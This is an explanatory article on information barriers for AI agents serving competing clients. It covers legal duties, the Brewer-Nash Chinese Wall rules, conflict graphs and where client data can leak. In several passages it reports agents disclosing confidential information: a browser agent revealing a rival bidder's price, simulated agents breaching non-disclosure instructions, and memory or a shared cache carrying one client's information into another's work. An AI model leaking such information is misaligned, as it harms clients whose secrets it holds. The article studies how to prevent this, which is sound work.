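# Information barriers for AI agents that serve many clients

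## What has to be kept apart when one agent serves many clients

An information barrier is any set of rules, systems and procedures that keeps one client's confidential information from people or programs working for another. Banks, law firms and accountants have long used such barriers among their staff, usually calling them "Chinese walls" or "ethical walls". The same problem arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by reading data and calling tools (programs that search, calculate, save or send), with little human input at each step. A firm that uses one agent for several clients gives it access to documents that those clients would not show each other.

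Suppose an advisory firm runs such an agent. On Monday the agent reads Bank A's plan to buy a regional lender, including the highest price Bank A would pay, and builds a valuation from it. On Thursday Bank B, a competitor, asks the firm which lenders it should consider buying. The agent could name Bank A's target and price outright. It could also put the regional lender at the top of Bank B's list without giving a reason, or suggest an opening bid just above Bank A's limit. Bank A could then lose the deal without either bank learning that the agent had used Bank A's plan.

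Firms are moving towards this kind of use. Major US banks now give agents working roles in trading, treasury and wealth management, and advisory work is next, according to Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. There is also one reported leak of deal terms. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wrote in November 2025 that a startup founder had emailed him to propose an acquisition and had disclosed a rival bidder's name and price. He said the founder's "browser AI agent" then sent a second email apologising for the disclosure. The Week (2025), in *"It was my fault" AI agent leaks biz secrets to Zoho's Vembu*, also reported that some readers suspected a human bluff. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats the episode as a genuine accident and raises the broader concern that agents will move information between settings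 that their users keep separate. A single social media post is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Confidentiality and loyalty

The firm in the example owes each bank two duties, and a barrier helps with only one of them.

Confidentiality forbids the firm to pass on a client's information or use it for anyone else. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, sets out both rules in *Confidentiality of client information*. A solicitor may not disclose what a client has confided, and may not use it except for that client's benefit unless the client consents. The unexplained ranking and the well-judged opening bid would therefore breach the duty, just as emailing Bank A's plan would. The duty also outlasts the engagement, so Bank A's plan needs protection after Bank A has left.

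English courts enforce this duty before any harm occurs. The accounting firm KPMG had helped Prince Jefri of Brunei with a lawsuit and had learned in detail what he owned and how he held it. About two months after that work ended, KPMG agreed to help the Brunei Investment Agency trace money that had left its funds, which was against the prince's interests. The House of Lords, in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), ordered KPMG to stop because it could not show that there was no risk of a leak. The prince did not have to prove that one had happened. Lord Hope, one of the judges, based the duty on principles that cover every kind of work in which a client confides in an adviser, so it very probably applies to an advisory firm that does part of its work through software.

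The duty of loyalty forbids the firm to act for clients whose interests clash. The SRA's *Conflicts of interest* defines a conflict as a situation in which the duties to act in the best interests of two or more clients conflict in the same or a related matter. It gives the example of two clients who each want to buy the same asset. If Bank A and Bank B both want the regional lender, the firm would have to advise each on how to beat the other. Using two agents on two sealed computers would not remove the conflict. Lord Millett, who gave the main speech in the KPMG case, wrote of an adviser in that position that "his disqualification has nothing to do with the confidentiality of client information", in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind*.

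Consent can cure a conflict of loyalties. An adviser who acts for two principals with potentially conflicting interests needs the informed consent of both, a principle the UK Supreme Court describes as "not in doubt". The SRA lets a solicitor act for rival bidders, except in a public takeover, if all of them consent in writing, it is reasonable to act for them all and, where appropriate, effective safeguards protect each bidder's information. A barrier can therefore be one condition of acting for both sides, but it cannot replace the others.

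Competition between two companies does not by itself create a conflict of loyalties. Large accounting firms audit competitors, and Lord Millett reasoned that the clients know this and so have consented to it. *Chinese Walls of the Mind* questions whether there is any conflict to consent to, since auditing one supermarket chain does not normally affect a rival chain's interests. But the rival's figures are still secret, so the firm may be free to serve both Bank A and Bank B on unrelated work and yet need a strict information barrier between them.

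The duty to keep one client's secrets conflicts with the duty to inform another when a single adviser serves both. *Conflicts of Duty* (Goubran, 2006) quotes an English judge's rule that a lawyer must put all relevant knowledge at the client's disposal, and should not act if unwilling to reveal it. Under that rule, an adviser who knows Bank A's ceiling price wrongs Bank B by keeping quiet and Bank A by speaking. Courts have sometimes softened the rule. In *Kelly v Cooper*, a case from Bermuda, an estate agent sold a beachside house without telling the seller that the same buyer was also buying the house next door, a fact that might have raised the price. The court found for the estate agent because sellers know that estate agents act for competing sellers and must keep each one's secrets. *Chinese Walls of the Mind* objects that the seller could not give fully informed consent without knowing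 what the estate agent was holding back. It is also unclear how the estate agent could have honestly answered the seller's question about whether the buyer would go above his first offer without what the article calls a "Chinese wall in his own mind".

An AI agent that has both banks' papers is in the estate agent's position. The firm can avoid this by using access rules, which limit what a program reads and where its results go, to ensure that any program working for Bank B has never received Bank A's plan. Whether the firm should accept Bank B's instructions at all is a question of loyalty, which people have to settle before the agent starts.

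### Fixed lists and rules that depend on history

Access control is the part of computer security that decides which requests for data a system grants. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives its classical question as whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given object under given conditions. A subject is a person or program that requests access. An object is a file or record that holds information. A label is a mark on data, or on a subject, that records which clients' information it contains.

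Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned the practice of financial firms into a formal rule in 1989, and their terms for grouping data are still useful. All the objects that concern one client form a company dataset. Clients that compete with one another form a conflict class, and no subject may read the data of more than one client in it. Each object's label names its dataset and its class. Let the advisory firm have six clients:

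| Conflict class | Clients |
|---|---|
| Banks | Bank A, Bank B, Bank C |
| Oil companies | Oil Company P, Oil Company Q |
| Airlines | Airline R |

Bank A's acquisition plan is labeled "Bank A, banks". Airline R has no conflict with any other client for now, but it would if the firm took on a second airline.

The usual way to control access is a fixed list. Before work begins, an administrator writes down which subjects may open which objects, and these permissions stay the same as the work proceeds. No such list works well for the six clients. If it allows the agent all three banks, nothing stops the agent from opening Bank A's files and then Bank B's. If it allows only one bank, the administrator has to guess which bank will need the agent.

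Brewer and Nash examined the fixed approach through the leading military model of their day, Bell-LaPadula, in which each user holds a clearance for certain categories of data. It can imitate a Chinese wall if every clearance covers at most one client from each conflict class. With three banks, two oil companies and one airline, there are six possible clearances that cover one client from each class (3 × 2 × 1), and each user would receive one at the outset. Suppose an analyst with clearance for Bank A has to take over Bank B because a colleague has fallen ill. The switch is safe only if the analyst has never opened a Bank A file, and the clearance does not record which files the analyst has opened.

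History-dependent access control fills that gap by deciding each request based on what the requester has already accessed or done. A week of requests from one agent that starts with no history illustrates the difference.

| Request, in order | Fixed list that allows all six clients | History-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | granted | granted |
| Oil Company P | granted | granted |
| Bank A again | granted | granted |
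| Bank B | granted | refused |
| Oil Company Q | granted | refused |
| Airline R | granted | granted |

If the agent had opened Bank B first, the rule would have closed Bank A to it instead. The firm can choose freely at the start, but each new client whose files the agent reads narrows the choice. Brewer and Nash's read rule works this way, and they pair it with a write rule that limits where a subject may put information afterwards.

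The record of past access matters more for agents than it did for staff. A human analyst usually knows which clients he has worked for and can decline a new one that conflicts with them. In Wei and Xiong's account, the user states a goal and the agent writes its own program, choosing what to open along the way. An employee who works for Bank B may ask only for an overview of the lending market, and the agent may decide that Bank A's valuation would help. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026) makes a similar argument about law firms on behalf of Harvey, which sells legal AI with such walls built in.

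### Where an agent can hold client information

A record of past access is a proxy for the information a subject now has. Brewer and Nash count only information that is on the computer and that the user has previously accessed, so their model leaves out what an analyst hears at lunch. The information an agent holds is easier to inspect than an analyst's memory, but it is stored in several places.

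- The current context is the text the model is working from at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation and any documents it has opened. Most language models train on conversations with a single user, so a model has no reliable way to track whose information is whose when several clients share one context, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).
- Persistent memory is what an agent stores in one session (one run from start to end) and can use in a later one. Monday's valuation can reach Thursday's task this way even if the firm clears the context every night.
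- The search index is a searchable copy of the firm's documents, from which the agent pulls passages that resemble its question. A question about lenders for Bank B will match Bank A's plan very well.
- Tool outputs are the results that programs return to the agent and the files they leave behind, such as a spreadsheet in a shared folder or a log of past searches.
- Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Further training on client documents can leave traces of them there, with no label attached and no simple way to delete one client's share.

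*Regulating AI Agents* describes a version of the last worry at Amazon. In 2023, the company warned employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT after finding that some of the chatbot's outputs closely resembled Amazon's data. The resemblance does not prove that the model was trained on that data, and an outsider would find it hard to establish whether it was.

Persistent memory can leak information without an attacker or a careless user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them to a shared "playbook" because they make later work go better. When a colleague asks what the group has been doing, the agent's summary reveals the first scientist's unpublished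 research direction. This can happen in ordinary use because the agent saves whatever helps, and nothing in the saved note marks it as confidential to one person.

Telling the agent to be discreet is a weak remedy. In the simulated workplace of *Trilemma* (2026), 41 of 135 agents revealed a private preference although their instructions forbade them to disclose personal information. Separating the agent's stored data is a stronger remedy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies it to OpenClaw, a framework in which one personal agent serves several people through different messaging channels with a shared memory. The paper splits that agent into four, each with its own memory files, transcripts and search index. The four share no files and can communicate only through a single tool, and a policy checks every use of it. If a firm separated the memory files but kept a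 common search index, information could still pass from Bank A to Bank B.

### Questions for whoever builds or judges a barrier

For the six clients, the work divides into questions that are best taken in this order, since the early answers constrain the later ones.

1. Which clients conflict, who decides, and how many separate agents do they need?
2. Once an agent has read Bank A's files, what else may it read, and where may it write?
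3. Whose history counts: that of the employee who sets the task, of the program, or of the single session?
4. Would dynamic separation of duty be enough? That is a rule, applied while work is under way, that stops one subject from doing two incompatible steps.
5. Which practices of banks and securities firms carry over from staff to software, and where have their barriers failed?
6. What do courts, regulators and clients require of consultancies, accountants and law firms before they accept a barrier as effective?
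7. How should the firm divide contexts, memories and indexes so that a file the agent may not open does not reach it by another route?
8. What has to happen before an email, a saved file or a tool call carries the agent's work to another client?
9. How can the firm test the barrier, and what could it show Bank A a year later as proof that the barrier held?
10. Which leaks would remain even if every rule worked as designed?

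## Deciding which clients conflict and how many separate agents they need

Someone has to list which clients conflict before any access rule can work. For an information barrier, two clients conflict if one could be harmed by the other learning what the first has told the firm, even if the firm is allowed to act for both. People have to make this judgement because it often depends on plans and disputes that the agent should not know about.

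To start quickly, Brewer and Nash suggest borrowing the sector headings from stock exchange listings and treating all companies under the same heading as competitors. Each client then belongs to exactly one conflict class, as the advisory firm's six clients do.

An agent may read at most one client in each class, so a class of *n* clients needs at least *n* agents if the firm is to use all its data. This is Brewer and Nash's Theorem 3. The largest class sets the minimum for the whole firm, and here that is three:

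| Agent | Clients it may read |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Bank A, Oil Company P, Airline R |
| Agent 2 | Bank B, Oil Company Q |
| Agent 3 | Bank C |

The firm reaches this minimum only if it plans ahead. Suppose the three agents each take a different bank and then all open Oil Company P's files, as the read rule allows. None of them may then read Oil Company Q, so the firm needs a fourth agent. Brewer and Nash give the same warning about five analysts who cover five car makers and all choose the same oil company. The theorem also applies only to reading, and the write rule can increase the number of agents needed.

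### Conflicts that do not fit into classes

Suppose Airline R starts a dispute with Oil Company P over the price of jet fuel, but has no quarrel with Oil Company Q. No set of separate classes describes this. If the firm puts all three companies in one class, an agent that has read the airline's files cannot help Q, even though Q and R have no conflict. If the airline stays in its own class, one agent may read the files of both sides in the dispute. If the firm instead pairs P with R, one agent may read both oil companies' files.

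The computer scientist T. Y. Lin made the general objection that separate classes assume conflict is transitive, meaning that if X conflicts with Y and Y conflicts with Z, then X must conflict with Z. In practice, X and Z may not conflict. *On the Design and Testing of Authorization Systems* (Sharifi, 2013) explains this point and credits it to Lin. *Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Gupta, 2009), a master's project that Lin supervised, illustrates it with the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was in conflict with both the United States and the United Kingdom, but those two countries were allies.

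How much this damages the original model is debatable. T. Y. Lin, in *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, writes of "a major flaw" in Brewer and Nash's proof, and Gupta concludes that their theory "collapses". But Gupta goes too far in calling conflict anti-transitive, which would mean X and Z could never conflict. Three banks, for example, can all compete with one another. The objection rules out separate classes, but a firm can still forbid anyone to read the information of two conflicting clients if it lists conflicts pair by pair.

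Fehis, Nouali and Kechadi (2016), in *A New Distributed Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, keep such a list for each company, naming every other company that conflicts with it. They require only that no company conflicts with itself and that every conflict is mutual. When a subject reads a company's data, the system adds that company's rivals to the subject's list of forbidden reading. Counting the fuel dispute, the advisory firm has five conflicting pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C, P and Q, P and R). An agent that has read Airline R's files may still read Q's, but not P's.

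### Counting agents by colouring a graph

The pairs make up a conflict graph, which has a point for each client and a line between any two that conflict. Each point gets a colour, and no line may join two points of the same colour. Each colour stands for one agent, which may read the clients of that colour. The minimum number of colours is therefore the minimum number of agents the firm needs. For the six clients, that number is still three, but Airline R has to move from Agent 1 to Agent 2 or Agent 3.

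The saving can be larger. Take five supermarket chains, V, W, X, Y and Z, whose territories form a ring around a lake, so that each competes only with its two neighbours. Separate classes cannot describe the ring without merging all five chains into one, since V must share a class with W, W with X, and so on round. Theorem 3 then demands five agents. Colouring needs three:

| Agent | Chains it may read |
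|---|---|
| Agent 1 | V and X |
| Agent 2 | W and Y |
| Agent 3 | Z |

Two agents would not be enough. They can alternate around the ring for the first four chains, but Z borders both Y, which Agent 2 serves, and V, which Agent 1 serves.

Cloud researchers have used colouring to solve a very similar problem. A cloud provider runs many customers' virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer) on each physical server, and attackers have stolen information from virtual machines on the same server as their own. Competing customers therefore have reason to want separate servers. *Mitigating Multi-Tenancy Risks in IaaS Cloud Through Constraints-Driven Virtual Resource Scheduling* (Bijon, Krishnan and Sandhu, 2015) sorts customers into as few groups as possible without putting conflicting customers together, then gives each group its own servers.

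They also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method finds the minimum quickly for every large graph. Any graph can represent a set of customers and their conflicts, and dividing those customers into *k* conflict-free groups is the same as colouring the graph with *k* colours. A fast method for grouping customers would therefore be a fast method for colouring graphs, which has long been known to be hard. Brewer and Nash's separate classes are an easy special case, in which the minimum number of groups is the size of the largest class.

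For a firm with a few dozen clients, the difficulty is mostly theoretical. Bijon and colleagues wrote a simple exact search that took about a hundredth of a second for 18 items with 30 conflicts, about four seconds for 30 items with 35 conflicts, and more than seven minutes for 50 items with 70 conflicts. Even that delay would be tolerable, because the firm can run the search before any agent starts work. With many more clients, the firm would need an approximate method, and the guarantees for those can be weak. One that Bijon and colleagues describe guarantees only that 100 clients who need three groups will be split into at most 60. It would still keep every conflicting pair apart, so its errors would make the firm pay for agents it doesn't need but wouldn't leak secrets between conflicting clients.

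New clients also arrive one at a time, so a firm can end up with more agents than it needed. Suppose four chains lie along a coast and each competes only with its neighbours. Two agents are enough if they take alternate chains. But if the two end chains sign up first and the firm gives both to one agent, that agent can't take either of the middle chains. The middle chains also compete with each other, so the firm ends up with three agents.

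A firm may not want to aim for the minimum number of agents. Brewer and Nash presented their theorem as giving the minimum number of analysts a finance house must employ, and analysts are expensive. Another copy of an agent is usually much cheaper, although it starts without whatever the first copy has learned. The number of colours is therefore best treated as a lower limit. Using one agent per client requires no colouring and makes changes to the list much easier to handle.

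### When the list changes

A change in conflicts forces the firm to separate clients only when a new conflict arises between two clients that share an agent. The firm doesn't need to separate anything when a conflict is removed, or when the clients in a new conflict already have different agents.

Bijon and colleagues measured how often new conflicts force virtual machines to move, by adding random conflicts to a running cloud. When each server could hold up to two customers from the same conflict-free group, adding 35% of all possible conflicts forced about 29% of the machines to move, but none had to move when each server held only one customer. Real conflicts are not random, so an advisory firm should not expect the same percentages. With one customer per server, though, no pattern of conflicts would force a move.

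#### Two clients begin to compete

A cloud provider can move a machine to another server, but moving an agent that has read both clients' files does not remove what it has read. Sharifi proves that once a subject has received information from two conflicting companies, no later step can correct the violation, not even destroying the files. The proof assumes a fixed list of conflicts, but its reasoning also applies to a list that grows, since a past read cannot be undone in either case.

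Some experimental evidence supports taking this seriously with language models. *When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026) examines models that keep a shared cache, which stores internal results from text they have already processed. The experimenters gave two clients conflicting goals, alternated their turns through one cache and later questioned the model separately for each client. They found interference between the two clients, and nothing in the way the model generates text prevented one client's part of the cache from influencing decisions for the other.

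The firm should therefore stop using the agent for either client and start a new agent for each, working only from that client's files. The new agents should not receive the old agent's notes, because a note about one client may be based on something the other said. If the firm saved a copy of the agent from before it read the second client's files, it can use that copy for the first client's work, an option it does not have with human staff.

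*On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) already let the list of conflicts change while a system was running. Its extra walls respond to what subjects write and block information that would otherwise pass indirectly between competitors. They would not detect a new fuel dispute or a change in the market, so someone still has to enter those by hand.

#### Mergers and subsidiaries

A merged company inherits the conflicts of both its parts. Suppose chains V and Y, which did not compete with each other, merge into a company that competes with W, X and Z. Agent 1 has read V's and X's files, and Agent 2 has read W's and Y's, so both now hold information from two sides of a conflict. Only Agent 3, which has read just Z's files, can keep working. It may also take over W, and the firm needs new agents for X and for the merged company.

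Rivals that agree to merge remain rivals until the deal closes, and it may fall through, so the line between them should stay in the graph until closing. If the firm learns of a merger before the public does, it should separate the agents as soon as it knows, so the people who keep the list have to be allowed to know too.

Subsidiaries are another reason to record conflicts as pairs of clients rather than as classes. If Oil Company Q owns a small bank, Q's data can belong to only one class in Brewer and Nash's model, either oil companies or banks. A conflict graph can connect Q to its oil rival and to all three banks. The cautious default is to treat a parent and its subsidiaries as one client, since information tends to move within a corporate group. If a subsidiary keeps its affairs from its parent, the firm can give the subsidiary its own point in the graph and connect it only to the clients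 it conflicts with.

#### Clients whose identity is secret

A list of conflicts reveals who the firm's clients are, and some clients do not want anyone to know that they have hired the firm. Bijon and colleagues address the same problem in public clouds, where a customer should be able to avoid competitors without learning who else is a customer. They suggest that each customer declare only its class and that the system generate conflicts with everyone else in that class. For the advisory firm, this would work for the banks, but it has the same limits as separate classes and would not identify the dispute between P and R.

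A small group of people therefore has to see the real names and add such pairs to the list by hand. Banks use confidential watch lists for a related purpose. The agents don't need access to the list, because a separate program can check each request and return only yes or no. Clients should not be able to dictate the list either. Bijon and colleagues point out that a customer who claims a conflict with everyone gets a private cloud at the provider's expense, and a client of the advisory firm could get its own agent the same way.

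#### Refusals that reveal a client

If an employee of Bank B asks for material on Bank A and the agent refuses, citing a conflict, the employee learns that Bank A is a client. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether language models keep to their assigned roles, includes a specification for a financial adviser that treats this as a clear breach. The specification also forbids denying that someone is a client. If an agent issues a denial whenever it can do so truthfully, users can infer that someone is a client when it declines to answer.

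A vaguer refusal can still reveal too much. In a test scenario from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent must protect an anonymous witness in an investigation, and even confirming that the witness works in the questioner's part of the company counts as a leak. Similarly, telling Bank B's employee "we have a conflict with another bank" would leave only two of the firm's clients as candidates.

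*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* includes a rule against giving reasons. A manager's agent asked when a man called Alex was free, and the first draft of the reply mentioned his doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. The rule blocked that draft, and the second gave only the times. But a language model decides whether a reply contains a reason, so a cleverly worded reason could get past it. For refusals, the firm can simply use a fixed sentence such as "No material is available for this request". The employee should see the same sentence, after the same delay, whether the company they asked about is a hidden client or has never dealt with the firm.

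Even when all refusals are worded identically, their pattern can reveal information. Suppose one agent reads Oil Company P's files and writes some of what it learned into Bank C's. Another agent, which has read the files of P's rival, Oil Company Q, then asks for Bank C's. A system that tracks where information has gone must refuse, although Q and Bank C do not conflict. An employee who knows they do not conflict could guess that Bank C's files contain a rival's information. Sharifi proves that a system that permits everything the policy allows cannot avoid making one agent's access depend on other agents' work. The firm can avoid this by being stricter than the policy requires, for example by giving each agent one client and access to only that client's files.

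## The Chinese Wall rules for reading and writing

Once the firm knows which clients conflict, it needs rules for what an agent may do after it has read one client's files. Brewer and Nash state their read and write rules as axioms and prove four theorems from them. Theorem 3 concerns how many subjects a firm needs, and the other three concern what the rules prevent.

### The read rule

Brewer and Nash write X(*o*) for the conflict class on the label of object *o* and Y(*o*) for its company dataset. For Bank A's acquisition plan, X is "banks" and Y is "Bank A". Axiom 1 requires two objects in the same dataset to also be in the same class, so a client cannot count as a bank in one file and as an oil company in another.

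The system keeps a matrix called N, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The entry N(*u*, *c*) is true if subject *u* has ever had access to object *c*. Every entry starts as false (Axiom 3) and stays true once it becomes true.

Axiom 2 is the read rule. The system grants subject *u* access to object *r* if and only if, for every object *c* with N(*u*, *c*) = true:

> X(*c*) ≠ X(*r*) or Y(*c*) = Y(*r*)

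In words, everything the subject has already accessed must be in a different class from the new object or belong to the same client. When the system grants a request, it sets N(*u*, *r*) to true. Axiom 4 lets a subject with an empty row access any object it requests. This also follows from the read rule, because there is no earlier access to check. A firm that lists conflicts pair by pair, to meet Lin's objection to separate classes, can replace "in a different class" with "not in conflict" and keep the rest of the rule.

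Suppose an agent of the advisory firm reads Bank A's plan, then Oil Company P's budget, and then asks for Bank B's plan. Its row of N changes as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Request | Answer | Bank A plan | Bank A valuation | Bank B plan | Oil P budget | Oil Q budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank A plan | granted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oil P budget | granted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
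| Bank B plan | refused | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the second request, the system checks one earlier access. Bank A's plan is in a different class from the oil budget, so the agent may read the budget. For the third request, the system checks two earlier accesses. The oil budget is in a different class from Bank B's plan, so it doesn't block the request. But Bank A's plan is in the same class and belongs to a different client, so the system refuses the request and leaves the row unchanged. The agent could still open Bank A's valuation, which it has never read, because it already has data from Bank A.

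### Why the read rule keeps competitors apart

Theorem 1 states that once a subject has accessed an object, it can access only objects in the same dataset or in a different class. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Some subject has then accessed two objects, *a* and *b*, that are in the same class but in different datasets.
2. One access came first. Call that object *a*, so N(*u*, *a*) was already true when the subject asked for *b*.
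3. The read rule grants *b* only if *a* and *b* are in different classes or in the same dataset.
4. Step 1 rules out both, so the system refused the request and the subject never accessed *b*. This contradicts step 1.

Under Theorem 2, a subject can access at most one company dataset in each conflict class. If an agent had accessed both Bank A's and Bank B's datasets, one file from each would be a pair of objects in the same class but in different datasets, which Theorem 1 rules out.

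*Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Horne and colleagues, 2024) restates all four theorems precisely enough for a computer to check the proofs. It adds a premise to Theorem 2, missing from the original, that the accesses already in N satisfy the read rule. This premise holds if N starts empty and changes only through the rule. An administrator who edits N by hand, for example to move an agent to a new client, could make the premise false.

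### How information gets around the read rule

The read rule controls which files a subject can open, but information can move from one file to another. Take the agent that has read Bank A's plan and Oil Company P's budget, and a second agent that has read only Oil Company Q's files.

1. The first agent writes a memo on Bank A's loans to the oil industry, includes figures from Oil Company P's budget and saves it among Bank A's files.
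2. The second agent asks for the memo. The memo's label is "Bank A, banks", and the second agent has never read a bank's files, so the read rule lets it have the memo.
3. The second agent now has confidential information from both oil companies.

N would not reveal the problem. The second agent's row shows one oil company and one bank, which is an ordinary and permitted combination.

Brewer and Nash give the same example with two users. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, retells it with two consultants, John and Jane, who both obey the policy. Malicious code hidden in a program that John runs (a Trojan horse) copies the data without his knowledge. An agent can do this without malicious code, because its task is often to combine whatever it has read into a new document, and a figure from Oil Company P could be useful in the memo.

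### The write rule and sanitised information

The write rule (Axiom 6) blocks the first step of the leak. A subject may write to object *b* only if the read rule allows it access to *b* and there is no object *a* that the subject can read for which:

> Y(*a*) ≠ Y(*b*) and Y(*a*) ≠ *y*₀

Here *y*₀ is a special dataset for sanitised information, which has been altered so that nobody can identify the client it came from. Apart from that exception, a subject may write to a client's files only if it has read no other client's files. The first agent has read Oil Company P's budget, so it cannot save anything in Bank A's files, even a memo that doesn't mention oil.

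The rule treats everything a subject writes as though it might contain anything the subject has read. This is crude, but it is also the rule's strength, because nobody has to read the memo and recognise Oil Company P's figures in it.

The same reasoning applies when agents pass work to each other. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a bank that separates an advisory agent from a trading agent. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each action is permitted by itself, so checking one agent's actions one at a time would reveal no violation. If the bank treats the delegation message as an object in the trading agent's dataset, the write rule stops the advisory agent from sending it.

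Sanitised information exists because analysts need to compare a client with the rest of its industry. Brewer and Nash put all of it in the dataset *y*₀, and Axiom 5 makes that dataset the only member of its own conflict class. Every subject can therefore read *y*₀, whatever else it has read, and doing so does not restrict where it may write.

Brewer and Nash do not explain how to sanitise information. They acknowledge that sanitising requires enough data to stop a reader from working backwards to the source, but they assume it is possible and say that experience has supported this, citing an earlier paper by Brewer. The advisory firm has only two oil clients, so an average of their drilling costs would not meet that requirement. Anyone who knows Oil Company P's cost could double the average and subtract that cost to get Oil Company Q's.

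The rules also prevent any agent from sanitising data. An agent that has read Bank A's files cannot write to *y*₀, because those files are unsanitised and belong to a different dataset, and an agent that has read no client's files has nothing to sanitise. The firm therefore needs a person or program that is not bound by the rules and that it trusts to remove whatever identifies the client.

### Theorem 4 and its repaired proof

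Theorem 4, the main result about writing, is that unsanitised information stays in its own company dataset, while sanitised information may flow anywhere. Unlike the first three theorems, it does not use conflict classes, so it also applies to a firm that lists its conflicts pair by pair.

Brewer and Nash's original proof has a gap. They collect every pair of objects between which information might flow, directly or through a chain of subjects, and then remove the pairs that the write rule forbids. This leaves only permitted pairs, but it does not show that a chain of permitted steps can never end in a forbidden pair. Capozucca and colleagues say that the proof jumps to the desired conclusion, and they regard Theorem 4 as the hardest of the four to state and prove properly.

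Their repair starts from Kessler's definition of flow. Information can flow along a chain of objects if one subject reads the first object and then writes to the second, some subject reads the second and then writes to the third, and so on. The theorem can then be proved one link at a time.

1. Take a single link, in which a subject reads *a* and later writes to *b*. N never forgets the read, so the write rule still takes *a* into account. It allows the write only if *a* is sanitised or is in the same dataset as *b*.
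2. Suppose a chain starts from an unsanitised file of Oil Company P. By step 1, the first link can end only in another of Oil Company P's files.
3. The next link starts from that file, so it too must end in one of Oil Company P's files. The same holds for every later link.

Oil Company P's secrets never leave its dataset, however many agents take part. Capozucca and colleagues confirmed this with two programs, one for the claim that each step preserves the write rule's condition and the other for the argument about chains.

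Together with Theorem 2, this guarantees that no agent can learn the secrets of two competitors, even indirectly, because each client's files contain no other client's unsanitised information and each agent reads the files of at most one client in a class. Capozucca and colleagues leave a machine check of this combined statement to future work.

Their checks also exposed a mistake that is easy to make when building such a system. Suppose an agent has read only Bank A's files, and the system gives it lasting permission to edit a memo among them. The agent then reads Oil Company P's budget, which the read rule allows. If the permission is still in force, the agent can add the budget figures to the memo. A system can avoid this by checking the write rule at every write. If it stores permissions instead, it must either refuse the new read or cancel the agent's permission to write to Bank A's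 files.

Under Brewer and Nash's rules, reading a new file can implicitly cancel a subject's permission to write, and the subject may not realise this beforehand. Capozucca and colleagues suggest warning the user first, since the user may prefer to skip the file and keep the ability to write. An agent that chooses its own steps needs this warning even more. It might open an oil company's file for a minor detail and then find that it cannot save the valuation it has spent an hour on.

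The original paper is also unclear about whether permission to write includes permission to read. If it does, writing to Bank A's files counts as access to Bank A and is recorded in N. If it does not, a subject that has read nothing may write to every client's files until its first read. Capozucca and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which interpretation is right but proved that both are safe, because a subject that has read no client's data can reveal only its own knowledge. This is true of a newly started agent only if its instructions, memory and weights contain no client's information.

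The last two axioms concern programs. A user may run only approved programs (Axiom 7), and each program may open only certain objects (Axiom 8). These limits apply in addition to the read and write rules and never loosen them.

### The comparison with Bell-LaPadula

Brewer and Nash also argued that the policy needed its own model because Bell-LaPadula, with its fixed clearances, could not express it. Bell-LaPadula also has a write rule, which lets a subject write to an object only if the object's categories include those of everything the subject has used as input.

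Their own example has nine companies in three conflict classes of three. The first class holds companies 1, 4 and 7, the second 2, 5 and 8, and the third 3, 6 and 9. Each company gets its own category, and category 0 is for sanitised information. A clearance may contain category 0 and one company from each class, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible clearances. They gave three users these:

| User | Categories in the clearance |
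|---|---|
| User-A | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| User-B | 0, 4, 8, 6 |
| User-C | 0, 7, 5, 9 |

This works as long as nothing changes. The three users cover all nine companies, no user can read data from two competitors, and Bell-LaPadula's write rule stops information from moving between companies.

When User-B falls ill, the managers want User-A to take over the work on company 8. User-A's clearance includes company 2, which competes with company 8. The clearance does not record whether User-A has opened company 2's files, but User-A's row of N, the matrix of past access, would.

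Brewer and Nash conclude that Bell-LaPadula can express either the user's free choice at the start or the compulsory restriction that follows it, but not both at once, as the Chinese Wall policy requires.

Brewer and Nash's argument against Bell-LaPadula holds when clearances stay fixed, as they do in most software permission lists today. It does not show that every version of Bell-LaPadula must fail, and Sandhu disputes their claim with a scheme in which a user's label grows as the user reads.

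### The cost of the write rule

Sandhu points out that the write rule is so restrictive that a subject that has read the files of two or more companies "cannot write at all". The agent in the earlier example can no longer write after its second read.

| After this request | Clients the agent may still read | Clients whose files it may write to |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | all six | any |
| Bank A, granted | Bank A, Oil P, Oil Q, Airline R | Bank A |
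| Oil P, granted | Bank A, Oil P, Airline R | none |
| Bank B, refused | Bank A, Oil P, Airline R | none |

After the second read, the agent cannot write to Bank A's files because it has read Oil Company P's budget, and it cannot write to Oil Company P's files because it has read Bank A's plan. Having read both, it also cannot write to the airline's files or the sanitised dataset. The agent can never regain its ability to write, because entries in N never go back to false. The rule blocks the agent even though the two clients do not compete, because a third party, such as an agent that has read Oil Company Q's files, might one day read what it wrote.

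Sandhu calls this consequence unacceptable for any system meant to be more than a read-only store of confidential information. Kessler similarly objects that subjects can write only during the system's early states. Some people who have built Chinese walls have avoided the write rule altogether. Capozucca and colleagues describe a Unix version that controls writing by a different method, and suggest that the effort of repeatedly checking the write rule may be one reason for avoiding it.

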